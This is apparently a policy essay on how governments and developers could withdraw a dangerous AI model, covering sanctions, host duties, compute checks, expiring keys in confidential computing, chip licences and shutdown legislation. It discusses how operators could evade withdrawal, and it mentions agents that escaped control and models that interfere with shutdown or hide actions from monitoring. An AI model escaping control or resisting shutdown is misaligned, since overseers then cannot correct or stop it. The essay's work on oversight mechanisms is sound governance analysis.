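### Tornado Cash, a program nobody could stop

In 2022 OFAC added Tornado Cash, software that had no operator to punish, to its sanctions list. Tornado Cash hides where cryptocurrency came from. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record of transactions that thousands of computers keep in sync. It consists of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run whenever someone sends them a transaction. A user pays a fixed sum into a pool that holds other users' deposits, and later withdraws the same sum to a new address by proving cryptographically that they made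 one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main pools.

OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, alleging that criminals had used the service to launder $7 billion, including at least $455 million stolen for North Korea, according to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*. The service's contracts kept running, and people were still using them two years later.

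The listing did affect the people who process Ethereum transactions. About every 12 seconds, a different participant, called a proposer, chooses the next block of transactions. Most proposers get their blocks from specialist builders through intermediaries called relays. *SoK* (2022), a survey of this market, reports that some relays refused to pass on transactions involving Tornado Cash. The largest relay, Flashbots, handled nearly 80% of blocks. At one point 79% of all Ethereum blocks complied with the sanctions, according to the *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024).

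*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that relays complying with OFAC sanctions began with more than 80% of the blocks sold through relays, then lost share to relays that did not comply. Every complying relay also let some forbidden transactions through. When OFAC added new addresses on 8 November 2022, Flashbots took two days to update its blacklist.

In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) also found that the share of non-cooperating blocks rose over time. But fewer and fewer participants processed Tornado Cash transactions, so access came to depend on a small group. Ethereum's financial rewards did not explain who refused to cooperate. Brownworth and colleagues say that participants' views of the government's legal authority and the clarity of the rules mattered more. Operators asked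 to withdraw a model might respond similarly, so compliance may fall if the legal basis of a government's order looks weak.

Excluding Tornado Cash transactions from 79% of blocks barely delayed a determined user, and only exclusion from every block would have shut users out. If each block has a 21% chance of including a transaction, the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.21, or 4.8 blocks, just under a minute. The chance of waiting more than five minutes (25 blocks) is 0.79^25, or 0.3%. If 99% of blocks excluded these transactions, the average wait would be 20 minutes, and at 99.99% it would be about 33 hours.

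Sanctions on Tornado Cash deterred ordinary users more effectively than they stopped its code. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked Tornado Cash on three blockchains from January 2020 to June 2025. Use fell sharply after OFAC imposed the sanctions, and the pools for large sums emptied first. Use had not recovered by June 2025, but that was only about three months after OFAC lifted the sanctions.

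This success would not carry over fully to models, because Tornado Cash depends on having many users. Someone who withdraws stolen money from a pool of 1,000 deposits hides among 1,000 possible depositors, but in a pool of ten, the thief hides among only ten. The listing frightened off honest users and so made the service worse for criminals too, whereas a model gives the same answers however many people use it.

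In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled against the Treasury in a case brought by six Tornado Cash users. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the government to block foreigners' property. The court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

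Sanctions on weights would probably hold up better on that point, since a developer usually claims rights in the weights and every running copy has an operator who can switch it off. But the same law exempts informational materials. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, says that courts relied on this exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and that an attempt to ban a free model file would face the same problem. He expects restrictions on services and transactions to survive in court more easily than a ban on a file. Sanctions also work best in practice against services, because services have staff, bank accounts and something to lose.

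### Listing a model

A sanctions-style list of models would need to identify each model by more than its name. An entry could give the hash of every official file, describe the danger and set a date by which operators must stop running the model. A testing body would keep a reference copy and compare suspect endpoints with it. The duties would fall on the companies that most operators and users depend on.

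| Company | Duty after a listing | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud or hosting company | Stop selling the model, and shut down customers' endpoints that offer it | Move to a cloud abroad, or run the model privately under another name |
| Model hub | Remove the files and block uploads with the same hash | Change the file slightly, or use another hub |
| Gateway | Remove every route to the model | Buy directly from a host |
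| Payment firm | Refuse payments to businesses that sell the model | Take cryptocurrency, or offer the model free |

Payment firms can already change what a hub hosts, as they did at Civitai. Hubs currently have few duties over what they host. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, argues that nobody is now responsible for harm from hosting open-weight models and that Congress should extend software liability to their distribution. The think tank CNAS (2026) proposes the milder step of having the Commerce Department set security-testing practices for clouds that run models from untrusted developers.

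OFAC treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own at least half of it. A similar rule for AI could treat any model made from a listed model as listed too. It would probably be harder to enforce, because a model's ancestry is recorded less often than a company's ownership, and fine-tuned copies are hard to recognise.

Strict liability would therefore be a poor fit. Suppose a host earns $10,000 from a customer's model that might be a disguised copy of a listed one, and expects a $377,700 fine if it is. The host would do better on average by dropping the model whenever it thinks the chance of a copy is above 2.6% (10,000 ÷ 377,700). It would drop many harmless models, and customers might have no way to prove that theirs were not copies. Punishing only hosts that knew they were running a listed model, or failed to make reasonable checks, would prevent much of this. But some careless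 hosts would escape punishment, so this rule suits faulty health apps better than models that help to design pathogens.

### Checking who rents the chips

Banks must verify who their customers are, a practice called know-your-customer. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out computing power. The checks would apply above a threshold that the government adjusts over time, and the companies would report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a company that rents out computing power can limit how much a customer gets and suspend access at any time.

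Heim, Fist and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), arguing that computing providers can secure AI systems, keep records for governments, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules. Withdrawing a model would rely mainly on verification and enforcement. A provider's billing records show who pays and for how many chips, but not which model the chips are running.

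In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finalised the proposal when the Biden administration ended a year later. Under the rule now in force, a supplier of advanced chips has needed a licence since 19 November 2026 if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide large amounts of computing power to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for such companies.

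The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,800 each. At eight GPUs per copy, 760 H100s could run 95 copies of a compressed trillion-weight model. So the rule may hinder companies that train models, but a holdout serving a withdrawn model to a few thousand customers would fall far below the threshold.

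The rule's treatment of what suppliers know would be more useful for a withdrawal. Suppliers should obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre refuses to provide the information, Katten says, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A rule on withdrawn models could likewise presume that a host knows what it is running if it refuses to let inspectors compare its endpoint with the reference copy. The chip rule can also apply to chips already in a data centre if their use changes, so a government can attach conditions that continue after a sale.

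Companies are already looking for ways to adapt. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports from anonymous sources that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has stepped up efforts to rent computing power in Europe. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, but the models it has already published would keep working.

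### The debate over Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, meaning that it trained K3 on Fable's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible and mentioned the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that American firms usually need a licence to supply. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to its own design changes. If the accusation is true, distillation gives the public another way to keep some of a closed model's abilities after its developer withdraws it.

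In 2025, US officials discussed an executive order that would have let American firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach, according to an Axios report cited in The Week's *China's 'open-weight' models might be the future*. Few hosts could give such a guarantee, so the order might have worked as a ban. When K3 revived the idea, a coalition of about 200 smaller technology companies objected that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models' spread.

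By November officials were discussing a milder plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report, describes the aim as discouraging use without angering industry or Beijing. The plan would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

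On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report that recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). The chairmen could not impose these measures themselves, and Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers.

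Only one order requires anyone to remove a Chinese model, and it covers DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security signed it on 24 July and published it in October, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026). It requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. The Pentagon already had its own ban. Private companies can still use the models.

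| Measure | Status at the end of November 2026 | Effect on copies already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting only with a security guarantee and liability | Considered, not adopted | None |
| Sanctions or Entity List designation for distillation | Threatened, no case known | None |
| Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion | None directly |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal systems and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended by the two House chairmen | None yet |
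| Removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | In force | Agencies must remove them |
| Licences for chips that serve Chinese companies | In force | None |

The Commerce Department added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore to the Entity List in late November because of the risk that it would divert chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba denies ever having diverted chips to such users (Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*).

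Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is on the Entity List, and its case suggests what listing Moonshot would achieve. American firms can still use Zhipu's open-weight models because, as Stout explains, the designation restricts exports to the company but does not prevent Americans from downloading what it publishes. In July, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that a later Zhipu model is the most capable open-weight model for hacking that the government has identified, and that someone could strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The designation may have made Zhipu's work harder, but it did not withdraw the models Zhipu had released.

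### Where the customers would go

A US ban on hosting K3 would bind American clouds, gateways and hubs, but hosts elsewhere could continue. The July 2026 commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* makes this objection and adds that American researchers would be at a disadvantage while everyone else kept access. Demand is large enough to attract new hosts. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

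Secondary sanctions could get many of the foreign hosts to comply. A cloud company in Germany or Singapore that takes dollar payments and needs the next generation of Nvidia chips would probably react as the Turkish banks did. A Chinese host serving Chinese customers has less to lose. The threat will also weaken if Huawei's chips become good enough to replace Nvidia's, and Freedom Bunker relays a report that DeepSeek is helping Huawei design the next ones. Some hosts might comply while others remain beyond the reach of US sanctions, and anyone determined to use the model could turn to those.

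Ordering American hosts to drop an open-weight model could leave honest customers worse off. One of the government's arguments against DeepSeek is that it may send sensitive data to servers in China, but a copy of the model on an American cloud need not send anything there. After such an order, some customers would switch to the developer's own service in China, which would create the risk the order was meant to remove. Investigators would also lose American hosts that can monitor misuse and answer court orders.

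Customers who comply also need time and money. The House Homeland Security Committee says that replacing models built into other products can take months. The committee compares these models with the Chinese telecoms equipment that small American phone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. Without similar help, a firm that has built its products on K3 has good reason to move its copy to a foreign host.

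Dries Buytaert, founder of the free web software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that before blocking a release, a government should have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that the block would not just move access to another country. A US hosting ban on a model already on thousands of machines would probably fail the second condition if one copy is enough to do the harm. It could meet that condition if the harm were fraud that needs hundreds of GPUs and cloud providers in other countries also banned hosting the model.

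## Can access be built to lapse unless it is renewed?

An operator that misses or ignores a hosting ban keeps the model. A developer could instead give operators one-day permission to run the model, renewing it for as long as the model seemed safe. To withdraw the model, the developer would stop renewing the permission, and even operators that did nothing would lose access.

The web has tried both methods. Websites use security certificates, which the issuer can revoke and which also expire on a fixed date.

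### How browsers handle revoked certificates

When a browser opens a secure website, the site's server sends a certificate, a signed file that ties the server to its web address. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files and can revoke one early, for example after a thief has copied the secret key that goes with it. Until browsers reject that certificate, the thief can pose as the website.

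The browser therefore has to find out that a certificate has been revoked. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, it can ask an authority about each certificate as the user visits a site, or keep a list of revoked certificates on the user's computer. For a long time the main desktop browsers asked an authority but loaded the page anyway if no answer came, a practice called soft-fail.

Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, explained in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), on his blog ImperialViolet, why browsers "soft-fail", accepting a certificate when they cannot check whether it has been revoked. Some public networks block all traffic until the user signs in on a secure page, so the browser cannot reach the authority to check that page's certificate. If browsers insisted on an answer, nobody could sign in to these networks, and a fault at one authority would make all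 of its customers' websites unreachable. But Langley compared soft-fail to a "seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because an attacker who can intercept someone's connection can usually block the check as well.

The checks also let the certificate authority see which websites people were visiting. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, handled about 340 billion checks a month at its peak in 2025. It switched the service off on 6 August that year, mainly for privacy, according to Aas (2025) in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. It now publishes only lists of revoked certificates.

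Size is a problem for revocation lists. Chrome's daily list covers about 35,000 of the four million revoked certificates, or about 1%. Mozilla compresses the full set into about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day, and Firefox now refreshes it every 12 hours.

### The move to short lifetimes

While Mozilla was fixing its lists, the industry chose to depend less on revocation. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstentions. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour.

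The table uses the dates in *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). The last column assumes that a thief is equally likely to steal a key on any day of the certificate's life, so on average half of that life remains.

| Certificates issued | Longest lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
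| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |
| Let's Encrypt's optional short-lived type | 160 hours | 80 hours |

Richard Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates* confirms that the first reduction in certificate lifetimes took effect on schedule. Let's Encrypt already issues 90-day certificates by default and will shorten them to 45 days by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

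The ballot's argument for this change applies closely to models. Revocation needs several parties to act, and it often doesn't happen on time even when everyone knows which certificates are bad. Expiry needs no message that an attacker could block, because the browser compares the date in the certificate with its own clock. Firefox does not check short-lived certificates for revocation, according to Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*.

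Short certificate lifetimes put more work on website owners, who need software that renews certificates automatically. Let's Encrypt has therefore kept its six-day certificates optional, as McPherrin (2026) explains in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*.

### DigiCert's 83,267 certificates

In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found that one of its systems had skipped part of a security check. Some customers had to prove that they controlled a web address by adding a random code to its public records, and DigiCert's software should have put an underscore in front of the code. DigiCert told customers that the practical risk was negligible, but a commenter on its incident report disagreed. Some companies let strangers create names under their own addresses and rely on the underscore to tell which names are reserved, so a stranger might have obtained a certificate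 for an address belonging to someone else.

The fault affected 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers, according to *DigiCert*, an incident report that Rowley, a manager at the company, posted on Mozilla's public bug tracker. Industry rules required DigiCert to revoke all the certificates within 24 hours, and Rowley wrote at first that he expected no delay.

DigiCert sent its notices at 22:36 UTC on 29 July. Many customers did not see them in time. Some took the email for phishing, and some resellers did not pass the warning on. Most customers still replaced certificates by hand, and those running telecoms networks, cloud services and healthcare systems said they could not finish within a day without interrupting critical services. The US agency CISA (2024) warned the public of possible disruption.

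One customer, Alegeus, which runs employee benefits portals for US companies, sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract, according to heise's *DigiCert*. On 30 July, less than four hours before the deadline, a judge temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking the company's certificates. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides from an industry meeting, summarises Alegeus's arguments that millions of people would lose access to their healthcare accounts, that DigiCert had made the mistake, and that seven more days would hardly matter. The counterarguments in the slides are that customers have to accept immediate revocation when the rules require it, and that the court had not received all the contract documents.

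About an hour after the order, DigiCert decided to delay revocation by up to five days, until 3 August at the latest. Rowley's later *DigiCert* report (2024) says that on 31 July the company tried to reserve the extra time for customers in exceptional circumstances. So many claimed to qualify that its staff could not review the claims, and on 1 August it gave everyone who had not already finished until 3 August. It revoked the last of the web certificates on 3 August, after five days instead of one.

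DigiCert had advantages that a developer withdrawing an open-weight model would lack. It knew its customers, its published terms allowed it to revoke their certificates without notice, and it didn't need their help to do so. It still missed the deadline by four days because its customers depended on the certificates. One commenter concluded that DigiCert should have revoked first and told customers afterwards. That would have kept the lawsuit from delaying revocation, but it would also have cut off the healthcare accounts.

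Six-day certificates would have made the episode much smaller. If their remaining lives had been spread evenly between zero and 160 hours, 75% would have expired during the 120 hours that DigiCert took. Customers with such certificates would also have had automatic renewal already. However, a judge who can forbid a company to revoke certificates could presumably also order it to renew them.

### Encrypted weights and a check on the machine

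A website's owner wants its certificate accepted, but the visitor's browser enforces the expiry date. A model runs on hardware that belongs to its operator, who may want to keep running it after it expires. Expiry can work only if that hardware enforces it and the operator cannot easily override it.

Modern server processors and some GPUs offer part of what is needed to make access lapse unless it is renewed. They can set aside a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine, including its administrator's software, should not be able to read. Cloud companies use this technique, called confidential computing, to reassure customers about their data, and a developer can use it to protect a model's weights.

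In Nvidia's published design, the developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the partner, who can store it but cannot use it. The partner then starts an approved program in the protected area. The hardware computes a code from the software it has loaded, much like a file's hash, and signs the code with a secret built into the chip. This check, called attestation, lets someone confirm remotely what a machine is running. A key service compares the code with the developer's list of approved software. If they match, the service sends the decryption key directly into the protected memory, where the program unlocks the weights.

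Under Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company that runs the machines manages power, networks and storage but should never hold the model's keys or its unencrypted weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the encrypted model as unusable until it reaches a verified machine, so someone who stole only the encrypted file could not run it.

A decryption key does not expire on its own, so the approved program has to enforce the time limit by erasing the key and the unlocked weights unless the key service has renewed its permission. Attestation also shows the developer that the partner is running the version with the limit and has not replaced it. The program also needs a clock that the partner cannot turn back.

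### A 24-hour key, hour by hour

Suppose a cloud company runs a model on 240 servers, using keys that expire after 24 hours, and the developer renews the keys for ten servers each hour. Customers normally use half of the capacity. At noon on Monday the developer stops renewing the keys.

| Time since renewals stopped | Servers still running the model | Share of normal demand they can meet |
|---|---|---|
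| 0 hours (Monday noon) | 240 | 100% |
| 1 hour | 230 | 100% |
| 6 hours | 180 | 100% |
| 12 hours (midnight) | 120 | 100%, with no spare capacity |
| 18 hours | 60 | 50% |
| 23 hours | 10 | 8% |
| 24 hours (Tuesday noon) | 0 | 0% |

In the first hour, ten servers request renewal, get none and erase their weights. Ten more do the same every hour, and customer requests move to the servers that remain. A server that restarts during the day also drops out early, because it loses the contents of its protected memory and cannot get a new key. Customers notice nothing until requests begin to fail after midnight, so the developer still has to announce the withdrawal beforehand.

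This arrangement is fragile because a fault in the key service would also stop servers from renewing their keys. Renewing well before the keys expire would leave time to repair the fault. If a key lasts L hours and each server renews every r hours, the first server stops L − r hours after renewals end and the last stops after L hours. With 24-hour keys renewed every 12 hours, the key service could be down for 12 hours without any effect, but every server would also run for at least 12 hours after a deliberate withdrawal. Two-hour keys renewed hourly would end all use within two hours but leave only one hour to repair a fault.

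A cooperative partner can shut down a model before a 24-hour key expires. Anthropic and Amazon switched off Fable 5 within about five hours of the government's order. The key would have mattered if Amazon had refused, or if nobody on duty had read the message. A developer could ask operators for an immediate shutdown and rely on key expiry to cut off any that did not respond.

Expiry also removes much of the operators' reason to wait for one another. In the earlier example, 20 clouds each had a 99% chance of complying, which left an 18% chance that at least one would hold out. If all 20 needed keys from the same developer, each would know that its competitors were about to lose the model too, and no cloud could profit by being the last to sell it.

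### Companies already using key release

Parts of this system are in commercial use. According to Fortanix, which sells the key service, the AI voice company ElevenLabs uses these parts to let customers in government, healthcare and finance run its models on their own servers. The AI company Cohere offers a protected version of its models in which an Intel service does the attestation, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

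Larger deployments exist too, but mainly to protect users' data. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open version of such systems, says that Apple runs its Apple Intelligence features on one and that Google's equivalent is hard to verify because its code is closed. Anthropic gives the security of model weights as one of its two main reasons for wanting the technology. It published design principles with the security company Pattern Labs in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which *OpenPcc* describes as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation.

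No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn a model by letting its partners' keys lapse. Products on sale already let a model run on a customer's machine while the developer controls the key, but they give little evidence of how a large cloud company would cope if the key expired, or whether it would sign a contract that allowed this.

### When an expiring key fails

An expiring key works only while every copy outside the developer's control stays encrypted. Anyone who obtains the unencrypted weights can run them on ordinary machines without the key service. If each of 20 partners had a hypothetical 1% chance a year of leaking the unencrypted weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, in the first year and 45% over three years. A developer that had already given partners unencrypted copies would also have to trust them to delete those copies.

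Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in protected hardware, and manufacturers issue fixes that the machines' owners must install. The design is weakest against someone who has the machine and plenty of time and money, as a hostile operator does. Developers can reduce the risk by choosing partners with guarded data centres and by refusing keys to machines without current fixes. These measures work much better with a few cloud companies than with thousands of unknown customers.

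An open-weight release can't include access that lapses unless renewed, because its purpose is to give people the unencrypted weights. A developer could instead offer an encrypted download that anyone could run with a renewable key, but its users would depend on the key service every day and lose much of what they want from open weights.

A failed key service could also stop the model at once in every hospital and business that used it. Browser makers chose to let pages load when the browser could not check whether a site's certificate had been revoked. Access to the model cannot work that way, because an operator who opposed the withdrawal could then keep the model running by disconnecting the machine. Backup services in several places and keys that last longer would make a total failure less likely, but longer-lasting keys would also delay a real withdrawal.

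### Licences for the chips themselves

Some researchers want to build the time limit into the chip, so that it applies whether or not the model is encrypted. This is usually called offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes one of the more detailed designs, which builds on earlier proposals by Aarne, Kulp and their colleagues.

In Petrie's design, a regulator issues each chip a licence, a signed file that names the chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. His example allows 10^15 cycles, which last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. When the chip starts, it checks that the signature is genuine and that the licence has not been used before. It then counts down the cycles as it works, and at zero it stops computing until it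 has a new licence.

The regulator can end a chip's use by issuing no more licences. The owner can download each licence on another computer and copy it across, so offline licensing works on machines with no internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a controllable pause button, because governments could use it to halt large AI projects even after the chips are in use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers a milder version, in which a chip without a licence runs at reduced capacity.

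Petrie thought that a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software, could add expiring licences to existing chips within a year. He read Nvidia's public documents as showing that the H100 already has the necessary security features, but he could not tell how much secure memory it has left for recording used licences. If a chip could record only 100 licences and had to last five years, each licence would need to cover about 18 days, which is a slow way to cut off access in an emergency. In his alternative, the chip requests fresh permission whenever it starts, which makes the system more complicated.

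Owners could also save up licences before a withdrawal, and anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could make new ones. Petrie suggests issuing a licence only after the chip has proved that it used the previous one, and requiring several regulators to sign it. Expensive physical tampering might defeat the limit on a single chip, but he considers that harder to repeat reliably across thousands.

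Chip licences are harder to defeat at scale than encrypted weights, because someone who extracts the plain weights once can copy them for everyone, whereas disabling the licence on one chip unlocks only that chip. This would be a real obstacle to a danger that needs a lot of computing power, such as mass automated fraud. It would do less where one running copy of the model is enough to cause harm, since a holdout would need only a few unlocked chips, or none if the model runs on a laptop.

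The main weakness of chip licences as a way to withdraw a model is that they do not distinguish between models. Petrie's proposal counts clock cycles, which are the same whether the chip is running a withdrawn model or reading medical scans. A regulator would have to identify the chips a holdout was using and then stop all work on them. This could be proportionate against a hosting company that had defied an order for weeks, but hardly against a clinic running one old model on a shared server.

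### Nvidia's objections

Chip-enforced licences remain proposals, and no AI chip on sale is publicly known to stop working when a regulator's licence runs out. In May 2025 a bipartisan group in the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require manufacturers to include technology for tracking smuggled chips. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* says the bill did not rule out remote kill switches. PC Gamer reported that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips allowed hidden access. Nvidia denied that they did.

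In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, answered both governments in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that building a kill switch into chips that run medical scanners and air-traffic radar would create a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile states would try to capture. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence damaged users' trust.

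Petrie's design, published the year before, avoids some of this. It gives the regulator no connection to the chip and no view of the owner's data, so it is quite unlike the Clipper Chip. The design could also be public, while part of Reber's case is against secret backdoors. If licences needed signatures from two out of three regulators, for example, one stolen key could not forge a licence and one regulator's failure could not stop every chip. Petrie adds that licensed chips might be sold to customers whom export rules now exclude, which would benefit Nvidia. The company has restricted its products before, limiting cryptocurrency mining on some of them in 2021.

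Reber's parking-brake objection still stands, because an owner who has paid for a chip would need a regulator's approval to keep using it for any purpose. The chipmaker's own signing key would also remain a single point of failure, because a thief who had it could pass off altered firmware as genuine. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips without conditions, but the risk to hospitals is still real.

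The objection is much weaker against keys for a single model. Nvidia itself publishes the design in which a developer holds the key to a model on someone else's machine. The customer agrees to this beforehand, and if the key lapses, the chips can run something else. Reber makes a similar distinction when he accepts optional software features that the user controls, though a customer who has accepted an expiring key does not control its renewal. Partners would probably want the contract to specify the grounds on which the developer may let a key lapse, since the developer could also do so to win a price dispute or please a government.

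## Who may order operators to stop, and should anyone hold that power?

A developer that wants its partners' keys to expire needs the partners to agree beforehand. A government can order companies to stop without their agreement if the law allows it. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 relied on export rules written for other purposes. Lawmakers in Washington and California have since proposed powers designed for AI models, and the European Union already has such a power.

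Much depends on whom an order to stop binds. In a hypothetical case, an American developer sells access to a new model and also publishes its weights. A large American cloud company offers the model under a contract with the developer. A start-up with 20 staff has downloaded the weights and sells inference, and a university runs a copy for its own researchers. A hosting company in Brazil, which has never dealt with the developer, sells access to customers around the world. Testers then discover that the model can help someone design a pathogen.

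### The European Union's power over developers

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission has been able to enforce such requests since August 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first hold a formal dialogue with the provider and can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

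The American developer is a provider if it supplies the model in the EU, wherever its offices are. The other four do not become providers just by running the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, and fine-tuning rarely uses nearly that much.

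The Commission could therefore order the developer, but not the start-up, to recall the model. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, so it is unclear what a developer would have to do about weights that other people have already downloaded. The developer could delete its own page and ask everyone else to delete their copies. National authorities have a separate power over AI systems. They could use it against a dangerous health app that contains the model, but they would have to act against such products one by one.

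### California's vetoed bill of 2024

American lawmakers first came close to a shutdown law with SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. It would have required the developer of any model that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it. Open-source developers had objected that they could not switch off other people's copies, and the final text applied this requirement only to models that the developer controlled.

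SB 1047 would also have required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down everything run by any customer who rented enough computing power to train such a model. This requirement would have covered the large cloud company but not the start-up's dozen GPUs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people used them.

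### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House on 23 July 2026. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules within 90 days that require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, end users' access to it and shut it down. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving dependent services to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023.

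The bill's rules apply only to a company that runs the model or a product containing it, offers the model to others as a service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Developing the model must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. The bill exempts anyone who runs or supplies a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

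The start-up earns far too little to qualify, and the university is exempt. The cloud company qualifies only if this one technology brings in $500 million. Even the developer may not qualify, because a company that gives its weights away may earn little from them. The test also uses the previous year's revenue. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so if Fable 5 counts as a separate technology, it earned nothing in 2025 and the bill would not have covered Anthropic's sales of it until 2027 at the earliest. The department could close this gap, since it would update the definitions every year and would have to consider how companies make their weights available. It could use the same authority to cover hosts of open weights.

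The department could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident" had happened. The main examples are a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or escaping control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. Testers have found that the imagined model could help a murderer, but nobody has died and no covered incident has happened, so the department would have to wait.

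A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights, confirm that it had complied, and tell each operator and user about the order "to the extent practicable". The developer in the example could notify the cloud company and its own customers, but it has no contact details for the start-up, the university or the Brazilian host. A public announcement might start the rush for copies described earlier.

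Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to qualify, that is about 15 times its daily revenue. A company that earned $50 billion a year from the model would take in $137 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine and keep 85% of its revenue. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would matter more than the fine to a company of that size.

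### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the same month. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include help with a biological weapon, so the secretary could act on the testers' findings before anyone was hurt.

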